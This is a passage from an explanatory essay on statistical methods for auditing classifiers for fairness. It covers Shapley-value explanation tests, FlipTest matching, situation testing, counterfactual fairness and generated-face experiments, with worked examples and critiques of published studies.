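*CTTVAE* (2026) found that TabDiff, a newer generator that learns to turn random noise into records in many small steps, distorts the correlations between features less than CTGAN does. But good average fidelity doesn't guarantee good coverage of rare groups. In *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026), restoring very rare categories that had disappeared barely changed the average scores, even though their absence can distort a fairness audit. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) found that developers had evaluated fairness for only two of seven representative methods for generating tables.

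LUCID–GAN's published results have no error bars, and generating more canonical inputs from the same generator would not provide them, because the new inputs would repeat any mistakes the generator had learned. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that analysts who treat synthetic records as real data get badly miscalibrated confidence intervals for this reason. Chance in training also affects results. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026) tested ten generators on Adult and COMPAS and found that changing the random seed affected the fairness results about as much as the interventions under study did.

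An auditor can measure much of this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, retraining the generator with a new seed each time, and recording how much the canonical sets change. Algaba and colleagues trained LUCID–GAN in a few minutes on an ordinary computer, so 50 repetitions should take a few hours.

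## Comparing explanations across groups

An explanation audit examines how the model scores real applicants instead of artificial ones. Income, job history and other features can contribute differently to the scores of different groups even when approval rates are equal, though the meaning of such a difference is debatable.

### Shapley values

Most of these audits use Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings among its players. In an audit, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between one person's score and the average score. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected score when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. For feature $j$ out of $p$,

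$$S_j=\sum_{T}\frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\big(v(T\cup\{j\})-v(T)\big),$$

where $T$ runs over all sets of the other features, including the empty set, and $v(T)$ is the average score when the features in $T$ have this person's values and the rest vary.

Suppose a lender uses two yes-or-no features, a steady job and savings. Applicants with neither score 0.1, those with only the job score 0.3, those with only savings score 0.2, and those with both score 0.8. Half of all applicants have a steady job and half have savings, independently of each other, so the average score is 0.35. The average is 0.55 among people with a steady job and 0.50 among people with savings. For an applicant who has both, the calculation is:

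| Order | Change due to job | Change due to savings |
|---|---|---|
| Job first | 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 |
| Savings first | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.45, which is how far this applicant's score is above the average. Shapley values always add up to the difference between an individual's score and the average. For a linear model with weights $\beta_j$ and independent features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is the population average of the feature.

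Interventional Shapley values draw the unknown features from the whole population, while observational ones draw them from people who share the known features, so the two can differ when features are related. For example, a lender might score people only by occupation in a town where all the men have one occupation and all the women have another. The interventional value for sex is zero, because changing sex alone never changes a score. The observational values split the credit equally between occupation and sex, because either one is enough to predict the score.

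One obvious way to audit a classifier is to look only at the Shapley value of the protected attribute. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2019), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, tried this on COMPAS. They couldn't query the real system, so they trained an imitation model to predict which defendants had received a low risk score. Race's contribution favoured white defendants, and its average size was 0.05, compared with 0.01 after they shuffled race at random. But the imitation model may have used race as a stand-in for information that COMPAS had and the public data lacks, so the result doesn't establish that COMPAS used race.

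A Shapley value of zero isn't conclusive either. Mougan and colleagues prove that it guarantees demographic parity for a linear model with independent features, then give a counterexample with dependent features. In the counterexample, the score is $X_1$, which is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a person's group is $X_1^2$. The Shapley value for group is zero in both versions, because the model doesn't use group and the average score is the same in each group. Yet a lender that requires a score of 2 would approve half of one group and none of the other.

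### Equal treatment and its test

Mougan and colleagues therefore compare the contributions of all the features together. Let $S(f,X)$ be the list of one person's Shapley values. Across a population, these lists form an explanation distribution. A model satisfies what Mougan and colleagues call equal treatment if this distribution is independent of the protected attribute:

$$P(S(f,X)\mid G=a)=P(S(f,X)\mid G=b).$$

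Their test applies the classifier two-sample test to explanations instead of features:

1. Split the data into three parts, and train the model on the first part if it doesn't exist yet.
2. Calculate the model's Shapley values for everyone in the other two parts.
3. Use the second part to train another classifier, called the inspector, to predict group from the Shapley values.
4. Measure the inspector's AUC on the third part, and test whether it is higher than 0.5.

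The inspector can also indicate which features' contributions differ most between groups.

Equal treatment implies demographic parity. Since Shapley values add up to the difference between a person's score and the average score,

$$f(X)=E[f(X)]+\sum_j S_j(f,X).$$

The score is a function of the list of Shapley values, so if the list is independent of group, the score and any decision made by thresholding it are too. A gap in positivity rates is therefore always a violation of equal treatment as well.

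The proof requires exact Shapley values for every feature the model uses, but the published inspector leaves out the protected attribute's contribution. It would therefore miss the lender that subtracts one point from every woman's credit score, as an input test would. Mougan Navarro assumes that the model doesn't receive the protected attribute. If it does, the auditor should include that attribute's contribution, which is zero for interventional Shapley values when the model ignores the attribute.

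The converse fails because feature contributions can differ between groups and still add up to the same distribution of scores. Suppose a lender's score is $f=x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ measures work experience and $x_2$ measures exam results. Among older applicants, $x_1$ averages +2 and $x_2$ averages −2. Among younger applicants, the averages are reversed. In the version by Mougan and colleagues, the feature that averages +2 in each group follows a bell curve, and the other is spread evenly between −3 and −1. Each group's score is therefore the sum of one draw from each distribution, so approval rates are equal at every threshold.

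If the groups are the same size, both features average zero in the whole population, so the Shapley values are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Experience typically adds 2 points to an older applicant's score and subtracts 2 from a younger applicant's. An inspector could tell the groups apart almost perfectly from these values, so the model violates equal treatment even though it satisfies demographic parity. The paper subtracts each group's own average instead of the population average, but the conclusion is the same.

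Checking the contributions one at a time can miss differences between groups, and Mougan Navarro criticises an earlier method by Scott Lundberg for doing this. In the example of renters and car owners from the discussion of input tests, suppose a lender adds a point for owning a car and subtracts one for renting. In group A, the renters own the cars, so everyone scores 0. In group B, the renters have no cars, so half the people score 1 and half score −1. Each contribution has the same distribution in both groups, but a lender that requires a score of 1 approves nobody in group A and half of group B. The full explanation distribution differs between the groups, although a logistic regression would again fail to detect the difference.

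### Simulations and census data

Mougan and colleagues first tested their method on 10,000 simulated people. Features $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each follow a standard bell curve. A hidden fourth variable, $X_4$, determines a person's group, and the researchers varied its correlation with $X_3$ from 0 to 1. In the "indirect" case, the outcome depends on $X_1+X_2+X_3$, so an accurate model must use the proxy $X_3$. In the "uninformative" case, the outcome depends only on $X_1+X_2$. The audited model used boosted decision trees. The researchers trained four logistic inspectors to predict group, each from different data.

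| Data given to the inspector | Indirect case | Uninformative case |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | AUC rises with the correlation | AUC stays near 0.5 |
| Scores | AUC rises more slowly | AUC stays near 0.5 |
| Features | AUC rises | AUC rises, a false alarm |
| Features and scores | AUC rises | AUC rises, a false alarm |

The study plots these results without listing the AUCs, but the best possible AUCs can be calculated for a model that learns the indirect case exactly. With a correlation of 0.5, the best possible AUC is 0.73 from the Shapley values and 0.63 from the scores. With a correlation of 1, it is 1 from the Shapley values and 0.77 from the scores. The AUCs from the scores are lower because adding the contributions together dilutes the information that $X_3$ carries about group.

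The main study with real data used the income task from the American Community Survey, with California records from 2014. Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict high income and compared racial groups in pairs across 30 bootstrap runs. They later added three other tasks from the same survey. The table gives AUCs averaged over 100 random samples. It includes the pair with the largest AUC from explanations in each task and two other income comparisons.

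| Task and groups | AUC from Shapley values | AUC from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Income, Asian and "other" | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Income, white and black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| Income, black and mixed-race | 0.603 | 0.523 |
| Employment, "other" and black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Commute over 20 minutes, Asian and black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Same address a year ago, Asian and mixed-race | 0.753 | 0.511 |

When the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the AUC was 0.501, as expected. In several comparisons, the explanations revealed group membership but the scores barely did. For commuting, the score distributions of Asian and black people were almost identical by other distance measures too, so such cancellation does occur in practice.

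The AUC also depends on the inspector. In the researchers' tests, the same kind of boosted model had an AUC of 0.634 with a decision tree as inspector and 0.821 with a logistic regression.

The study compared the inspector's coefficients with those obtained after assigning groups at random, and identified education as the main proxy in the income task, with hours worked mattering less. But in a separate experiment with linear models, comparing white people with the "other" group, the coefficient for education was −0.007, compared with 0.579 for type of employer and 0.348 for marital status. The main proxy seems to depend on the model and the groups.

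Ranking features by these coefficients can also be misleading. For a linear model with independent features, Mougan and colleagues show that the inspector's coefficient for feature $j$ is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(X_j,G)}{\beta_j\,\mathrm{var}(X_j)}.$$

Each coefficient has the model's weight $\beta_j$ in its denominator, so halving the model's reliance on a feature doubles that feature's coefficient. An auditor can correct for this by multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of that feature's contributions.

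### One rule, different people

The lender that adds up experience and exam results applies one rule to everyone, so an older and a younger applicant with the same experience and results would get the same score for the same reasons. Older applicants get more points for experience only because they have more of it. The test has detected that difference in experience, and it is odd to call it a difference in treatment.

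This problem also arises in ordinary linear models. With interventional Shapley values, each contribution in a linear model is $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, which is the feature shifted and rescaled. If every weight is nonzero, the contributions reveal exactly as much about group as the features do. Equal treatment then holds exactly when the input data are independent of group, so the model fails whenever the features it uses differ between groups. For any model that doesn't receive the protected attribute, the explanations are calculated from the features, and the scores can be calculated from the explanations. The best possible AUC for predicting group from explanations is therefore no higher than the best from features and no lower than the best from scores. The published census comparisons omit the AUC from features, so they don't show how much the explanations add to a plain input test.

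The size of a contribution hardly affects the result either. The earlier model $X_1+X_2+0\cdot X_3$ ignores the strong proxy $X_3$ and passes. If the weight on $X_3$ changes to 0.001, the best possible inspector's AUC rises from 0.5 to 0.92, although the AUC from scores stays at about 0.5. A logistic inspector with the usual penalty on large coefficients would probably miss such a small contribution, but then the result depends on how the penalty is set in the software.

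An experiment with decision trees fits this reading. Trees with one or two levels had lower AUCs than deeper ones, and Mougan and colleagues describe the simpler models as less unfair. A one-level tree uses a single feature, so its explanations can't reveal much about anybody, but that doesn't make the tree fairer to the people it rejects.

The researchers defend their definition with an argument about proxies. Mougan Navarro writes that hiring someone for better grades is fair, but not if the grades depend on ethnicity. On this view, an employer who applies the same grade requirement to everyone may still be passing on the effects of worse schools. The concern is serious, but it is closer to indirect discrimination than to what most people mean by unequal treatment. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the thesis's own account of university admissions, in which equal treatment means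 assessing every application by the same criteria. A university that used the same criteria for everyone would fail the test if grades differed between groups.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a thesis by one of Mougan's co-authors, makes the stronger claim that an inspector which beats chance "proves that the model is treating groups differently", even when outcome rates are identical. The lender with one rule is a counterexample. Elsewhere in the thesis, Ferrara acknowledges that a model's output can be correlated with sex because sex is correlated with a legitimate feature such as education.

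He proposes a different test for that problem, designed for rankings. It removes the parts of the ranking and of group membership that the relevant features can predict, then measures whether the remainders are related. It would find no such relationship in the lender's scores, because experience and exam results fully determine them. This nearly answers the objection, but the auditor has to decide which features are relevant. If the auditor includes postcode, a lender that discriminates through postcodes also passes.

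The equal treatment test can detect when a classifier applies different rules to different groups. If a lender gives men two points for each year in work and women one, the contributions differ even when men and women have worked equally long. But a high AUC alone doesn't distinguish this lender from one that gives everyone the same points. The test is more useful for finding the features through which group differences affect the scores. An auditor can then ask the lender to justify using those features, since the test can't show whether using them is acceptable.

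An older approach is to ask people which features are fair to use. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues define a model's process fairness as the share of people who consider all of its features fair to use, as quoted in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, a paper on a newer measure. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes three versions of the question, in which people judge a feature without knowing its effects, assuming it makes the classifier more accurate, or assuming it increases the disparity between groups. Surveys are expensive and their results may vary between populations, but they address whether using a feature is legitimate, which a statistical test does not settle.

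### Explanations for similar people

Comparing only people with similar features is one way to tell whether a model applies different rules to each group or the groups just contain different people. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, call their version group procedural fairness. The auditor picks 50 people at random from one group and matches each with the most similar person in the other group. Repeating this in the opposite direction gives 100 pairs. The auditor then calculates everyone's Shapley values and uses the maximum mean discrepancy to test whether they differ between the groups. A p-value of 0.05 or less means the model is procedurally unfair.

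The researchers tested the measure on small neural networks. They built some to be fair, using only features weakly correlated with the protected attribute, and others to favour one group.

| Network | p-value | Gap in positivity rates |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, features weakly related to sex | 0.943 | 7.9 points |
| Adult, all features | 0.012 | 18.0 points |
| Dutch census, features weakly related to sex | 1.000 | 14.0 points |
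| Dutch census, all features | 0.000 | 35.5 points |
| COMPAS, features weakly related to race | 1.000 | 18.2 points |
| COMPAS, all features | 0.619 | 23.9 points |
| COMPAS, trained to widen the gap | 0.001 | 36.7 points |

The first COMPAS network gives similar people similar explanations but still has an 18-point gap between groups in its predictions. The measure can pass a model whose outcomes differ because the groups' features differ, while the equal treatment test would probably flag that model. A lender can also pass while relying on a proxy such as postcode. If the model doesn't receive people's group, two people with identical features must get identical explanations, however much the model relies on postcode.

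Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary COMPAS network has a relatively unbiased decision process, but its p-value of 0.619 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Two independent samples from the same distribution would give p-values averaging about 0.5. The fair networks averaged close to 1, probably because matching makes the two sets more alike than independent samples would be. The test is therefore lenient, and 0.619 is well below the 1.000 of the COMPAS network built to be fair. A p-value also measures the strength of the evidence, not the amount of unfairness, so it changes with the number of pairs. With few pairs, the test often failed to detect the unfair networks.

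The matches have to be close. On German Credit, where the test set had only 200 people, a network built to be fair had a p-value of 0.525. Drawing matches from all 1,000 records raised it to 0.708. In an experiment on the Dutch data, the result stabilised once the researchers had about 1,200 records to choose from. When real matches are scarce, they suggest generating artificial ones, which worked better than poor matches on German Credit. More data doesn't always help, because the groups may barely overlap. In the example with experience and exam results, almost no older applicant resembles any younger one.

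Fair outcomes and fair procedures can each occur without the other, but Wang and colleagues found that they coincided in many cases. Every network they classed as procedurally unfair also had a gap in positivity rates of more than 10 points. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, therefore overstates the result when it takes these experiments to show that the two are "genuinely independent".

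*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) avoids matching by explaining the same person's score twice. It uses integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference point to the person's actual features. The reference point is the typical profile of group A in one explanation and of group B in the other. Both profiles come from people with the same true label. The measure is the difference between the two explanations after scaling.

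The objection about one rule for everyone still applies. Suppose the lender scores every applicant by adding two features, and its typical creditworthy applicants have features $(2,-2)$ in the older group and $(-2,2)$ in the younger one. An applicant with features $(2,0)$ gets contributions of $(0,2)$ against the first profile and $(4,-2)$ against the second. The explanations differ only because the reference points do.

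Amri-Jouidel and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the value of a chosen performance measure between two groups. The corresponding fairness criterion holds when each group's share is half. They then trace the shares to individual features. This method explains an output metric but doesn't test whether the model's reasons differ between the groups.

### How much the explanation method matters

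All these audits assume that the explanations describe the model accurately. Interventional and observational Shapley values can differ, as the example of the town with segregated occupations shows. A developer who wants to pass an audit can also make explanations unfaithful to the model.

Mougan Navarro argues that the choice between interventional and observational values matters much less when an auditor compares whole distributions. On the census income task, the AUC was 0.736438 with interventional values and 0.736439 with observational ones, and the two AUCs were just as close on the other three tasks. The inspector's coefficients were also nearly the same, except the one for hours worked, which changes sign in the printed table, probably because of a misprint.

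However, both the model and the inspector in this experiment were linear. With a linear model, the two versions are usually different mixtures of the same features, and a linear inspector can recover the same information from either. The AUC would then barely change even if the explanations for individuals did. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the boosted trees in the main study.

Mougan and colleagues also tried LIME, which explains a prediction about a person by fitting a linear model to randomly generated inputs close to that person's. On the simulated data, LIME gave similar AUCs, but the results were less stable and took much longer to compute.

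Wang and colleagues compared Shapley values with integrated gradients and with a simpler method that multiplies each feature by its gradient. The three versions of their measure had correlations close to 1 on every dataset. The gradient methods took about a quarter of a second on average, compared with 85 seconds for Shapley values. But the comparison used logistic regressions with features centered at zero. For the raw score of such a model, all three methods reduce to weight times feature value, so close agreement was almost guaranteed. For neural networks, *Algorithmic Fairness* is right to warn that the measure depends on the explanation technique. An auditor should repeat the test with at least two techniques on the actual model, and treat the result as unresolved if the verdicts differ.

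## Changing or matching group membership

An auditor can also run a controlled experiment on the model by changing a person's group, keeping the rest of the application the same, and checking whether the decision changes. The result is easier to interpret than a difference in explanations. However, it is hard to decide what should stay the same, since a woman who had been born a man might also have had a different job, income and family role.

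### Flipping the attribute alone

The simplest experiment is to change only the recorded sex or race and resubmit the application. This requires black-box access but no true labels. It would quickly expose the lender that passed an input-distribution test despite subtracting one point from every woman's credit score. With the bell-curve scores in that example, switching the recorded sex would change the decision for 34% of women and 34% of men, always in favour of the male version of the applicant.

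Changing only a person's group membership does not detect bias that arises through proxies. Suppose a lender approves everyone who lives in the north of a city and refuses everyone else. If 80% of men and 30% of women live in the north, the approval rates differ by 50 percentage points. But changing an applicant's sex without changing the address never changes the decision.

Flipping one attribute can also produce an impossible applicant, such as a female "husband" in the Adult data. Such an applicant has the same drawback as an unrealistic canonical input.

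### Matching the groups with FlipTest

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, compare each woman with a similar man instead of an altered copy of herself. The basic procedure for groups of equal size is:

1. Pair every woman with a man, using each man once, so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible.
2. Run the classifier on both people in each pair.
3. Collect the women whose decisions differ from their partners'. These women are the flipset.
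4. Compare the women in the flipset with their partners, and rank the features by how much and how consistently they differ.

The pairing is an optimal transport problem, like the one used in the hypothesis test described earlier. For example, an employer adds each applicant's years of experience to their hair length in inches and hires everyone who scores at least 12. Two women and two men apply.

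| Pair | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years, 10 inches: 14, hired | 6 years, 4 inches: 10, rejected |
| 2 | 8 years, 2 inches: 10, rejected | 11 years, 1 inch: 12, hired |

This matching is optimal because swapping partners would increase the total distance between them. The employer hires half the women and half the men, which satisfies demographic parity, but the decision differs within each pair. The long-haired woman is hired and her partner is not, while the more experienced woman is rejected and her partner is hired.

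Equal numbers of flips in each direction always cancel in this way. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which the employer hires both people, $f^+$ the number in which it hires only the woman, and $f^-$ the number in which it hires only the man. It hires $b+f^+$ women and $b+f^-$ men, so demographic parity holds exactly when $f^+=f^-$. Parity can therefore hold even when there are many flips. Matching only people with the same true label gives a similar result for equal opportunity.

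With exact matching, a person's partner can change drastically when the auditor draws a new sample. Black and colleagues therefore train a generative adversarial network to create the partners. Its generator takes a real woman's record and produces an artificial man's. Training rewards records that resemble those of real men and penalises distance from the original woman's record. This method is more stable than exact matching but introduces errors. When the researchers matched two identical groups and used a deliberately complicated classifier, 167 decisions flipped one way and 148 the other, although perfect matching with unlimited data would have produced no flips.

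### The policing and hiring studies

The policing study used Chicago's Strategic Subject List, arrest data that the city collected to identify likely victims or perpetrators of violent crime. Earlier work had found little bias in models trained on these data, so Black and colleagues built a biased one. It used only age and narcotics arrests, which are correlated with race and arguably less relevant than arrests for violence. Of the 3,683 black people it marked as high risk, 1,290 had white counterparts marked as low risk. Only four of the 37,877 black people marked as low risk had white counterparts marked as high risk. The ranking of features correctly placed narcotics arrests first.

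This shows that FlipTest can recover a bias that the researchers planted in a very simple model, which is easier than finding an unknown one. A second test, restricted to people whose true label was high risk, misleadingly suggested that the model favored black people. It found 102 black people marked as low risk whose white counterparts were marked as high risk. But the white people in this test were nearly all young, and optimal transport has to match everyone, even when nobody similar exists, so it paired some older black people with much younger white ones.

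For the hiring study, the researchers used artificial data with two features, experience and hair length, and an algorithm designed to equalise hiring rates. It hired 27% of men and 30% of women. Among 10,000 women, 1,215 were hired while their male counterparts were rejected, and 715 were rejected while their male counterparts were hired. These 715 women had shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The model had used long hair as a stand-in for being female, which raised women's hiring rate but made short-haired applicants of both sexes less likely to be hired.

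The counts also show some error in the matching. With exact matching, the difference between the two kinds of flip would equal the difference in people hired, or about 300. It was 500, so the model hired about 25% of the artificial men instead of 27%. That error is too small to explain nearly 2,000 flips, but an auditor could easily mistake it for a bias of two percentage points.

### People with the same features or the same rank

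FairTest, an older tool, uses a decision tree to divide people into subgroups with similar features, then looks for subgroups in which decisions are correlated with group membership. Black and colleagues compared the two tools on a risk score that uses only the number of prior arrests. People with no arrests are rated low risk, people with two or more are rated high risk, and those with one are rated by coin toss. In one group, 56% of people have at least two arrests, compared with 25% in the other.

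FairTest found an overall correlation but a weaker one in every subgroup it examined, because people with the same number of arrests have the same chance of a high-risk label. FlipTest roughly matched people by their rank within their own group, so someone with two to four arrests in the first group corresponded to someone with one arrest in the second. It found 2,572 flips among 10,000 people, all of which disadvantaged the first group.

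The right comparison depends on whether arrests are a fair basis for the decision. If they are, FlipTest raises a false alarm, as the equal treatment test does for a lender that applies one rule to different people. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, FairTest misses the bias because it compares people with equal arrest records. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the choice depends on the setting.

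Situation testing also compares people with similar features. In its original form, investigators send pairs of equally qualified people, such as a black and a white applicant, to the same landlord or employer. An auditor with a database of a lender's past decisions can apply the same idea without querying the model, by finding the ten women and ten men whose features are closest to those of a rejected woman. If the lender approved three of these women and eight of these men, the 50-percentage-point difference suggests that sex affected her result.

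As in Ferrara's test for rankings, the result depends on which features the auditor treats as relevant. If address is one of them, the lender that approves only northerners passes. If not, women will have matches with similar incomes but different addresses, and the gap will appear.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use a causal model to work out what else would have changed if a person had belonged to another group. Let $U$ stand for background factors that nobody records and group membership doesn't affect. A prediction is counterfactually fair if, for a person in group $a$ with features $x$,

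$$P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow a}(U)=y\mid X=x,G=a)=P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow b}(U)=y\mid X=x,G=a)$$

for every possible prediction $y$ and every other group $b$. The left side describes the prediction for the person as they are. The right side describes the prediction for the same person if they had belonged to group $b$, with every feature that group membership influences changed to match.

One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of one race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. The causal graph is

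$$\text{race}\rightarrow\text{car colour}\leftarrow\text{aggression}\rightarrow\text{accidents}.$$

To put numbers on this, suppose a car's redness equals the driver's aggression, plus one point if the driver belongs to group A. A driver in group A has a car with a redness of 3. Finding the counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Infer the background factor from the record. The driver's aggression must be 2.
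2. Change the driver's group from A to B.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on group. The car's redness becomes 2.

One insurer charges $100 per point of redness and ignores race. A second charges the same rate but subtracts one point for drivers in group A. The table shows what each insurer would charge this driver and the person each method compares them with.

| Method | Driver in group B used for comparison | First insurer | Second insurer |
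|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the attribute alone | Same driver, redness 3 | $300 and $300 | $200 and $300 |
| Situation testing | Another driver, redness 3 | $300 and $300 | $200 and $300 |
| FlipTest | Driver of equal rank, redness 2 | $300 and $200 | $200 and $200 |
| Counterfactual fairness | Same driver, redness 2 | $300 and $200 | $200 and $200 |

Flipping the race attribute and testing for counterfactual fairness give opposite results for two insurers. One insurer never uses race but charges group A more for the same accident risk. It passes the flip test, because changing race doesn't change the price, but it fails counterfactual fairness. The other charges everyone according to risk, but can do so only by using race explicitly, which the law may forbid. It satisfies counterfactual fairness but fails the flip test.

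FlipTest uses no causal graph, but it agrees with the causal method here because aggression has the same distribution in both groups, so drivers of equal rank are equally aggressive. If one group were more aggressive, matching by rank would pair drivers with different accident risks.

Black and colleagues also compared the two methods on law school data, using a classifier that predicted whether students would finish their first year in the top half of the class. Kusner and colleagues had modelled undergraduate grades and entrance exam scores as the result of race, sex and an unobserved "knowledge" variable. When Black and colleagues used this model to change black applicants' race, 811 predictions rose from the bottom half to the top half, compared with 835 under FlipTest. No predictions fell under either method. The classifier gave race a direct weight, so this bias was relatively easy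 to find. Despite the similar totals, the methods may have flipped different people, and FlipTest's flipset tended to contain applicants with higher grades and scores.

### What the graph must assume

One way to build a counterfactually fair model is to use only variables that the protected attribute doesn't influence. In the law school example, this means estimating each applicant's knowledge and predicting from that. The graph assumes that knowledge is independent of race, but the admissions data can't confirm this because knowledge isn't observed. If segregated schools affect what people know, then knowledge is a consequence of race, and a model based on it is not counterfactually fair.

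Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, point out that two causal models can agree on all observations and all experiments but imply different counterfactuals, so even perfect experiments might not show which counterfactuals are right. For example, suppose half of each group passes an exam. In one model, a hidden coin toss decides whether each person passes, whatever their group. In the other, heads means a pass for group A and a fail for group B, and tails means the reverse. Assigning people to groups at random would give a 50% pass rate in both models, but in the second, every person would have had the opposite result in the other group.

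*Counterfactual Fairness* acknowledges that it needs strong assumptions. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that stating them is an advantage, because intuitive ideas of fairness also rest on causal assumptions, which usually remain hidden. This is a good reason to draw the causal graph, but the graph may still be wrong. Black and colleagues add that disparate impact law doesn't require the protected attribute to have caused the disparity, so a causal test may clear a system that is still illegal.

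### Whether sex is a separate cause

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) objects to the causal graphs themselves. It discusses graduate admissions in the 1970s at Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, the rates were roughly equal or slightly favoured women, but women applied more often to competitive departments. The usual graph has a direct arrow from sex to admission and a second path through choice of department. Judea Pearl, who developed this kind of causal model, treats the direct arrow as intentional discrimination.

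Separating the arrows in a causal diagram requires modularity, the assumption that one causal link can change while the others stay the same. An analyst must be able to change an applicant's sex while holding fixed the department they chose, or change how sex affects that choice without changing what sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this treats sex as a bodily trait that then has social effects. In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society. Removing them would then change the category itself, somewhat as changing how a bishop moves in chess would make it a different piece.

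Pearl and others have replied to the related objection that race and sex can't be causes because nobody can manipulate them. They argue that something can be a cause even if no experimenter could change it. This doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's complaint that the thing to be changed has not been defined coherently.

Kusner and colleagues avoid part of the problem because their method changes the consequences of group membership along with the membership itself. They would also count an effect of sex that runs through department as unfair, unless the analyst chose a version of the method that exempts it. But they still need a graph in which sex and department are separate variables.

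Hu and Kohler-Hausmann instead propose a diagram of the practices and beliefs that make up a social category. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes such a diagram as a basis for debating which practices are discriminatory. The diagram could help an auditor decide which proxies matter, but it doesn't provide a calculation to run on a classifier.

The objection has less force against more modest experiments. Even if race cannot be separated from a person's other characteristics, an auditor can still change the name at the top of a CV and measure the effect on a model's decision. Calling that effect race discrimination is an interpretation, which needs an argument about what the name represents in the model.

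### Generated faces

A photograph has no field for race or sex that an auditor can change, so auditors of image classifiers use generative models to alter faces. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) tested software that classifies faces as male or female. Earlier research on photographs of parliamentarians found the highest error rates for dark-skinned women. But light-skinned women in those photographs almost never had short hair, so either skin tone or hair length could have caused the higher error rates.

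The researchers generated 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces that varied in skin tone, hair length and gender. After removing unrealistic, ambiguous and young faces, they had 5,335 images. They tested two classifiers of their own, which had shown the familiar pattern of errors on the parliamentarians. On the generated faces, skin tone had no consistent effect on error rates. Error rates were higher for women with shorter hair, but hair length made almost no difference for men.

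If the errors are probably due to hair, they need a different remedy, but the disparity in the original photographs remains. Being misclassified affects a dark-skinned woman in the same way whether or not her hair was the cause.

The experiment works only if the generator changes one trait at a time. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers corrected the direction in which they adjusted the generator's internal numbers, which removed the unwanted change in their examples. They also paid people to rate every image for traits such as age, makeup and smiling. They used those ratings instead of the intended traits and adjusted for remaining differences with a regression. The regression can't adjust for traits that nobody rated, such as earrings, which the researchers later found might have mattered.

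Dash and colleagues use a causal graph to decide which traits should change together. For example, making a face older should also make grey hair more likely. They measure bias by the balance of changed labels:

$$\text{bias}=P(0\rightarrow1)-P(1\rightarrow0).$$

A score of 1 means that the alteration always changes the label from 0 to 1, and −1 means that it always does the reverse. They tested a classifier that predicts whether people in a set of celebrity photographs are "attractive", with these results:

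| Alteration | Labels changed | Share of changes to "attractive" | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair, pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair, pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair, pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brighter image | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

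Pale skin raised the score with every hair colour. According to the paper's text, most changes for blond hair with pale skin were to "not attractive", which contradicts the positive score.

Brightening the image changed more labels than any other alteration, yet its bias score is almost zero because the changes cancelled out. Like demographic parity, the score can miss effects on individuals that offset each other in the total. Dash and colleagues say that a classifier with a score of zero is counterfactually fair, but it isn't fair in that sense to individuals if changing a protected trait would alter many of their labels. An auditor should report the share of labels that changed as well as the bias score.

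Their generator can't reproduce a photograph perfectly, so they compare each altered face with an unaltered reconstruction instead of the original. They also chose not to alter sex, because they doubted that anyone could draw an unbiased graph for it. They describe the method as an early prototype, unsuitable for deployment.

### Names on CVs and case files

Language models can judge a CV or a medical file as ordinary text, so the experiment is easy to run. The auditor changes the name and asks the model for a decision on each version. Economists have long run the same kind of experiment on human employers. Kline, Rose and Walters, for example, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and found that employers contacted applicants with distinctively white names more often.

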